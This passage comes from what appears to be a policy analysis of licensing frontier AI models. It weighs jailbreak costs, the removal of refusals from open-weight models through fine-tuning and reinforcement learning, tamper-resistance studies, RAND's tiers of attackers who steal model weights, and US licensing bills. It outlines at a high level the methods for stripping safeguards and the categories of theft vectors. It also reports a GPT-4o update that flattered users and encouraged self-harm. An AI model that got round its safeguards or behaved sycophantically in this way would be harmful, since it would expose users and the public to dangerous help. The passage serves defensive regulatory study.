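Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because they were too expensive to run on this scale. They acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models, although improved safeguards had made this much harder. This record is a strong reason not to assume that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would resist jailbreaking, but it does not prove that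 they would fail, because his examples, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, are older than the models FAR.AI tested.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used its list of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets the standard if it has reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing practical help in the five domains. The standard limits the adversary by method, as a safe's burglary rating does, although the 67 listed attacks can be combined into many more.

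Timm and colleagues say passing the standard does not show that a model is secure, because the standard omits some jailbreaks, including every adaptive one, and other kinds of harm. Failing is more conclusive, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. A regulator could therefore reasonably refuse a licence to a model that failed, but would need further evidence to approve one that passed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. A minimum standard for every company would also help, because attackers can move to the least protected model.

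A published list gradually becomes easier to pass. FAR.AI sensibly gave developers its full results before publication so they could improve their safeguards, but a company could block the listed combinations without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences develop. A licence that referred to "the Minimal Standard" would have to specify whether the version in force on the day of approval or the latest version applies.

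A model could also pass by refusing too much. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model produced anything, even without a jailbreak. That is a good result only if the interface still lets legitimate chemists and security researchers through. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. The index uses common attack techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions, so it shares the Minimal Standard's main limitation. Developers and regulators still have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

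Newer models have already made FAR.AI's July results less useful as a guide to current products. In September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 had done better than any other model in an outside test of refusing hazardous biological tasks while completing routine ones. But biology was already the domain where Grok 4.5 had resisted FAR.AI's attacks. The security vendor F5 ranks the later Grok 4.7 third on a different index in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Neither result gives the cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons or explosives, where Grok 4.5 did badly. Finding out whether that cost has risen would require repeating FAR.AI's test on the new models.

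## Access to fine-tuning and open weights

FAR.AI's cost estimates concern attackers who can only send requests to a model. Some attackers can also train it, because several companies sell fine-tuning as a service and developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Safeguards that still act | Remaining limits on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
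| Chat product | Type requests | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, bans | Query budget and his own time |
| Developer interface | Send requests automatically from his own software | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, bans | Query budget |
| Fine-tuning service | Train the company's model on his own data | Filters, monitoring, bans and checks on training data; refusals may weaken | Query budget, and the training runs the company allows |
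| Weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Only what training built into the model, until he alters it | Compute, data and skill |

Zhang places the critical boundary at the publication of the weights, because the developer cannot control the copies people download. The developer has no more control over unpublished weights once someone steals them.

### Fine-tuning services

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early warning that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the user meant no harm and trained it on common, harmless datasets, although the effect was smaller than with harmful data. At the time, OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released its Llama models openly.

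The result for harmless data matters because an attacker may not have to do the fine-tuning himself. If an honest company accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for customer service, the attacker can use that company's chatbot.

The company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, test the resulting model and keep its filters in place. But attackers can prepare data that passes the screening and still weakens the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem. A reference adversary with fine-tuning access therefore needs both a query budget and a training budget, which is the number of examples he can submit before the company bans him.

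### What possession of the weights changes

In the earlier example, bans and identity checks raised the cost of 1,000 jailbreak attempts to $5,050, nearly all of it for new accounts. Someone who runs the model on their own or rented machines doesn't need those accounts. They pay only for computing, and nobody tracks failed attempts, so they have no query budget in the usual sense. They also have little reason to keep looking for jailbreaks, because they can fine-tune the model once to remove its refusals.

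The adversary still needs compute, data and skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and is more concerned about highly motivated attackers.

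Only one person has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because that person can then publish the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A regulator worried about novices would therefore have to define the adversary as the most capable person likely to share an altered copy, who may be a hobbyist with no wish to hurt anyone.

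The novice would still have to run the copy, which for a very large model probably means renting machines in a data centre. This gives governments some leverage. The US telecommunications agency NTIA considers size important to whether takedown requests can limit a model's spread, because large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can also work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

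### Refusals under tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained five of these, all versions of a Llama 3 model, to resist tampering. The study covered nine kinds of tampering, nearly all of them fine-tuning, with a search over 40 settings for each kind on each model.

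A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The team chose the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some tampered models looked dangerous but had lost much of the ability they would need to give useful help.

Every model, including the five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best against it. The test measures compliance with requests, not the accuracy of the answers. Still, the results are strong evidence that a licence for an open model of this size should not rely on refusals.

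Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence against tampering often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights based on a batch of examples. A regulator should therefore have outsiders, rather than the developer, test tamper resistance and let them choose their own methods.

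### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns their contents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. The study measured the effect using fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

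The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, with no apparent loss of general ability. The team then fine-tuned them on biology texts like those the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times more than earlier defences that developers add after the main training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

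The filter failed when the testers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped it from using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right passage could read it himself, unless he needs the model to explain or combine material that he would not understand.

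Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) have since tested the method on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of it.

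| Parameters | Computing needed to restore performance |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

An exaFLOP here is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The largest model in the table had twenty times as many parameters as the smallest and needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing, but restoring it still cost only $47 to $79. Cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but these models are too small to infer that safely. The team also measured performance on standard scientific tasks, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

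### Writing a bound in tokens or dollars

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this expensive. A licence would have to specify how expensive, and might do so by requiring that an outside team with a stated computing budget and any data it can obtain be unable to fine-tune the model above a stated score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

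Steps are a poor unit for such a bound because their size varies. A step in *Deep Ignorance* covered up to about 33,000 tokens, while one in the protein study covered about 262,000, eight times as many. Tokens are better, and a common rule of thumb converts them into computing:

Operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For *Deep Ignorance*, 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million is about 12.6 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour and costs $4 an hour to rent, so the attack would take 10.5 chip-hours and cost about $42. Using the running times that O'Brien's team reported, they estimate $50 on a newer chip. They treat this as roughly the price of undoing the filter.

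That is far below the $30,000 available to the novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. At the same prices, $30,000 would pay for about 217 billion tokens of fine-tuning, or two-fifths of the model's original training. Training the model from scratch would cost about $76,000. That cost limits how much protection any filter can provide, since nobody would pay more to undo the filter than to train an unfiltered model. The limit is much higher for a frontier model, but it drops as soon as another developer releases an equally capable model without the filter.

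Computing may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for very little extra. They place more hope in the cost of data. The collection they used, together with its related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and they suggest that good data for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But for proteins, most of the data is already public. Someone who assembles a dangerous dataset can also share it, so that later attackers don't have to pay for it.

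A bound in dollars also shrinks over time, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose the price of computing halves every h years, and better methods halve the computing an attack needs every m years. A bound that starts at B₀ dollars is then worth, after t years:

B(t) = B₀ × 2^(−t/h) × 2^(−t/m)

With invented rates of h = 2 and m = 1, a bound of $100,000 falls quickly:

| Years after release | Cost of the attack |
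|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $35,400 |
| 2 | $12,500 |
| 4 | $1,560 |

To keep out a novice with $30,000 until four years after release, the regulator would have to require safeguards to withstand a $1.92 million attack on release day. Falling prices would not affect a bound set in tokens, but a better method that needs fewer tokens would still weaken that bound.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

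Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the models' refusals and asked how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) defines the attacker in unusual detail. The attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, at least $1 million, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

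The team acted as this attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers. Rewarding compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's abilities. The team then trained one version, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 overall and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk.

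Training the model for hacking made little difference. It failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it had hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker with the weights can make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but failed attempts on a live system might expose the attacker.

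These results may understate the worst case, because the team had limited training data, used fairly simple tools and did not retrain the model on the documents it had filtered out. But the team probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what rival open models could do, because it did not give those models the same malicious training.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data, including by roughly halving several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* filtered more aggressively and found a clear effect. A regulator therefore learns very little from an applicant who says only that it "filtered the training data".

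The hacking results in particular are a poor guide to newer models. Zhang notes that by December 2025 the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. Each new model would need its own worst-case test, and such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

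### Can a regulator license an open model?

The main argument against setting a bound on tampering is that nobody can recall open weights after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Suspending a licence would stop the developer from distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working. The bound would therefore have to hold for as long as the model remained useful to an attacker, even against methods invented after the regulator approved it.

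This seems decisive against a licence that relies on safeguards alone. Supporters of open models can answer that a licence need not rely on them. If a skilled team spends $1 million trying to make a model give dangerous help and still gets little, it hardly matters that a novice can remove the model's refusals. The reference adversary then determines how hard the testers must try. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability to share one risk category, and the supporters' argument is convincing for the weaker ones.

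It becomes less convincing near a dangerous level of capability, because better tools and training methods can improve a model after its release. A regulator could require a safety margin. Tse and colleagues propose something similar, with warning thresholds that take effect at lower capability levels for open models than for closed ones. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, since that depends on future methods.

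Another possible basis for a licence is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from open models that are already public.

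Wallace's team used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models and concluded that the added risk was small. But small additions accumulate. If regulators approved every model that scored no more than 3 points above the best one available, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points without any of them failing the test. Wallace's team warns about this and recommends considering absolute risk too. NTIA also rejects the idea that one unsafe model justifies releasing another. A regulator could reasonably use marginal risk alongside a fixed limit on capability, but not in place of one.

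The case for licensing open models also depends on their benefits. Researchers can examine them directly, and hospitals or banks can run them without sending data to the developer. In a letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions (Slater, *Supporting Openness & Safety*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among other benefits (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

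A national licence also has limited reach. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is already public, refusing a licence to an American one would do little to stop an attacker. Refusal could still matter a great deal if the American model would be the most capable one available. Some Chinese developers also take the problem seriously, since Z.AI, which makes open models, helped write the framework that proposes stricter thresholds for such models.

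Regulators could also get better evidence by requiring a staged release. NTIA observes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, when restricting it is much harder. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers for adversarial fine-tuning, and publish them only if the results were acceptable. This would catch dangers detectable with current methods before the weights were published.

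## Security levels for protecting model weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to stop people from stealing them, because a thief gets almost everything an open release would give him. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five classes of attacker, ordered by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should thwart the attacker class of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reprints the definitions unchanged.

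| Class | People and expertise | Budget | Time | Already in place | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | $1,000 | Several days | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person broadly capable in information security | $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal infrastructure for cyber attacks | SL2 |
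| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
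| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The figures are rough upper limits, so the classes leave no gaps. The criminal gang with $50,000 and two specialists counts as OC3, though it falls between the tiers of Goemans and colleagues.

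The budget covers only the operation itself. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for very little, so its $10 million buys much more than a new group's would.

The higher security levels offer weaker assurances against the attackers they are meant to stop. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. SL4 also covers only "most" standard operations, and the leading states can carry out more than 100 of these a year. If SL4 stopped 90% of them and a developer faced ten independent operations, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

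### How RAND built the levels

The team interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked for frontier AI companies and six worked on information security for governments. From these interviews and published sources it listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could help someone reach and copy the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
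- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI
- gaining indirect access to data or networks
- entering premises or handling equipment
- attacking through suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

The team listed an attack vector if they found a real case of its use. Without one, they listed it only if several experts described cases that were not public, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely.

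The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protections. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks too. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion instead of a mathematical average.

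These scores helped decide where each defence belonged. If f(v, k) is the score of attack v for class k, the measures against v first appear at level:

L(v) = the smallest k for which f(v, k) > 1

An attack with hypothetical scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5 would therefore call for a defence from SL3 upwards. The cut-off is cautious, but small errors can change the result. If the experts had given OC3 a 1 instead of a 2, the defence would have moved to SL4, and a company at SL3 might not have it. Eight of the 38 attacks scored more than 1 only for OC4 or OC5.

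The team adjusted the results in further consultations and produced a benchmark for each level, listing the estimated minimum measures. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and requires staff to use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 completely isolates stored weights from outside networks, except for production use. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

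One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take at least 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ seconds, or about 231 days. Like a safe's rating, this protection is measured in time. That would probably be too long for an OC3 group, which has several months, but not for an OC4 operation, which has a year. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

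### Why a benchmark does not prove resistance

RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder OC5.

RAND also suspects that its scores for states are too low. Many national security experts told the team that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A list based on public cases will therefore tend to miss the newest methods.

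A company could also adopt nearly every measure and still lose its weights through a weakness it had neglected, such as a less secure extra copy. Strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak ones against bribery. This is a problem for any licence that adds up points for individual measures.

Common Criteria laboratories rate a product by attacking it, whereas the RAND levels describe what experts believe a secure company would have. A regulator could get evidence closer to the laboratories' by giving a red team the resources of an OC3 attacker, which are ten professionals, several months and $1 million. The SL3 benchmark already calls for an elite outside team with access to design and code. Few people outside government could imitate an OC5 attacker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises led by US military and intelligence agencies, including physical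 intrusion and tests with insiders' credentials.

Even well-tested levels would be only one part of a licensing system. A separate RAND study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care lists four essential elements: security requirements, capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

### Algorithmic insights

An attacker who cannot steal a model may still be able to steal the knowledge needed to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extend the security levels to "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements.

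The team kept the five attacker classes and consulted 20 experts in a workshop and follow-up interviews. It identified 44 vectors in nine categories and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Six of the vectors are new, and most of these concern what people can overhear, observe or remember.

Insights are harder to guard than weights because someone may be able to convey one in a short conversation. The experts considered several attacks feasible even for OC1, mainly because these attacks exploit mistakes by the defender's staff. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments. At ISL2, this is an informal practice of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, staff may not work on insights remotely, and some might have to live on site.

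The insight levels supplement the weight levels, but a company can reasonably choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. For a licence focused on novices, weights will usually matter more, because a thief who steals a training method still needs computing, data and engineers to produce a model. The exception is techniques that need few resources to improve a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model. Theft of these techniques could make another developer's model more dangerous even if the original developer's weights stayed secure.

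### The SL5 standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, is trying to make developers capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March.

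The draft begins with buildings, hardware and organisational skills because these take years to develop. Facilities need controlled entrances and shielding against signals that leak from equipment. Chip makers need years to develop security features, so their customers have to ask for them before the chip's architecture is decided.

Parts of a single system can also be designed against different adversaries. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models for existing commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. A data centre meant to withstand OC5 could therefore depend on chips that their makers designed against a much weaker attacker.

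Under the draft, the whole development network has no connection to outside networks. Systems that use the weights directly sit in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. The team lists as an open question whether this limit might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. It is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

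SL5 would go far beyond what a licence concerned with novices needs. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would be valuable enough for a state to make stealing them a top priority.

Like a reactor, model weights sit in a building that a government can help defend. A licence could therefore leave defence against the most capable thieves to the state, as nuclear licences do for attackers beyond the design basis threat. Nevo goes further and proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

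### What developers commit to

In one edition of its comparison of company safety policies, METR found provisions on weight security in 11 policies and capability thresholds in nine. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers directly to RAND's security levels. Anthropic mostly uses its own standard, ASL-3.

| Developer and model capability | Weight security | Attackers beyond its aim |
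|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: severe misuse involving weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation | "Security Level 2+": SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | States |
| Google DeepMind: substantially faster AI development | SL3 | States |
| Google DeepMind: full automation of an AI research team | SL4 | Top-priority state operations |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | States, sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state |
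| Anthropic: novel weapons | At least ASL-3 as its own plan; roughly SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | Depends on which version applies |

These commitments are weaker than they appear from the numbers. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their benchmarks, and presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field. It may also accept less security if similar models have less, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the stricter level for misuse but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

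Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. In 2025, Anthropic described ASL-3 as strong protection against non-state attackers. SL3 should also stop insiders, including a senior member of the research team, whom Anthropic might well class as a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for models that could automate AI research. It says their developers should argue that theft of the weights will not make anyone, even someone backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4. But RAND matches SL4 only to states' standard operations, and a model that valuable could easily attract a top-priority operation. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It had started two such projects by April 2026, according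 to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

Competition partly explains the gap between plans and recommendations. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused alone, less responsible ones could take the lead. Nevo reported earlier that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

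It is harder to find out what companies have achieved. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the standard with Claude Opus 4, but this is the company's own account. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker offers an estimate because the information is not public. The speaker also says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. RAND's benchmark rules this out from SL2 onwards.

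### Setting the two adversaries together

A licence could certify that a model's safeguards withstand novices and, separately, that its weights are safe from amateur thieves. Even if both findings were correct, novices could still get unrestricted access if a criminal group stole the weights and published them.

In 2024, RAND pointed to at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of a leading model's weights, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

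Let j be the chance that a novice gets sustained harmful help through a jailbreak in a given year. For each type of thief k, let sₖ be the chance that he steals the weights and rₖ the chance that they then become public. If the novice can run a public copy, and the routes are independent and theft is fairly rare, his chance of getting help is approximately:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − j) × (1 − Σ sₖrₖ)

The following figures are invented:

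| Thief | Chance of theft in a year | Chance the weights become public | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or opportunist (OC1–OC2) | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Criminal group or insider (OC3) | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| State (OC4–OC5) | 20% | 5% | 1% |

If j is 1%, P is about 4%, so a licence based only on jailbreaks would understate the danger by a factor of four. Halving j would reduce P to about 3.6%, while halving the chance of theft by OC3 attackers would reduce it to about 3.1%. In this example, the state is five times as likely as the OC3 attackers to steal the weights, but it adds only half as much as they do to the novice's chances.

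The regulator therefore has to ask both whether the novice could steal the weights himself and who else might steal and publish them. For its weapons threshold, Google DeepMind relies on the first question. It reasons that the actors who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3. That may be true, but they would gain just as much from weights that an OC3 group had stolen and posted online. Google DeepMind recognises that a leak could be very damaging, and the extra measures in its Level 2+ should make one less likely, but its stated reason for stopping short of SL3 is still inadequate.

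Anthropic gave a better argument for its exclusions when it narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025. It reasoned that danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them one. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is equivalent to claiming that j is much larger than the sum of sₖrₖ in the formula.

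Simple arithmetic gives this some support. Anthropic estimates that universal jailbreaks would be public on no more than one day in five to ten, or at most 37 to 73 days a year. If there is a 3% annual chance of a public leak, at a random time of year, the expected number of exposed days in the first year is only about five. But a day of exposure from a leak is more useful to an attacker, because a novice can keep a leaked copy indefinitely, while a developer can fix a jailbreak.

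The two adversaries can also be compared by budget. The novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has up to $30,000, three times the budget of an OC2 operation. He may know nothing about computer security but could hire someone who does. The team developing novel weapons that Anthropic describes has millions of dollars, more than an OC3 operation costs. A licence that requires safeguards to stop that team should therefore require at least SL3 for the weights, and probably more.

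If the reference adversary is a novice, SL3 looks like a sensible starting point. It covers criminal groups and disgruntled employees, who seem much more likely than a state to publish what they steal. Its protection against insiders is important because one disgruntled employee could publish the weights without the money or time that RAND attributes to a criminal group.

A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and demand SL4 for a model that strangers can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars. The extra security would do little to keep novices from getting harmful help, though it could still stop a state from obtaining a copy.

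### When the thief keeps the weights private

If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, novices gain nothing. A finding that the safeguards withstand novices would remain correct, so a regulator concerned only with novices would not need to require SL4 or SL5. That changes if the licence also requires the safeguards to stop states with weapons programmes, because a state that stole the weights would have a copy of the model without those safeguards.

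Some thieves would fall between these cases. A criminal group might keep the weights and sell the model's answers, which would give novices with money much of what they would gain if the weights were published. A state might lose control of its copy. The breaches that RAND cites include one reported in 2017, in which WikiLeaks obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools.

Theft also matters less if an equally capable open-weight model already exists, or if the stolen model is too large for a novice to run. Both conditions can change during the life of a licence, because developers may release comparable open-weight models and cheaper computing lets more people run a stolen one.

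Private theft is also the hardest kind for a regulator to notice. If someone publishes the weights, the developer will probably find out and can tell the regulator. A licence could require developers to report suspected thefts too, but RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years.

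## The attacker in current licensing bills and AI laws

Before a regulator could license a model, someone would have to choose the novice and the thief that its safeguards must stop. US politicians have discussed licensing AI since 2023 without settling on either. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. In September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing by an independent body. Congress enacted neither idea, and later proposals relied more on testing. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks and add reasonable safeguards before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy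 for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious federal proposals of late 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which a company needs approval before releasing a model. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

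The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This could work much like a licence. Maloy argued in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

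Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without him. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised version the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

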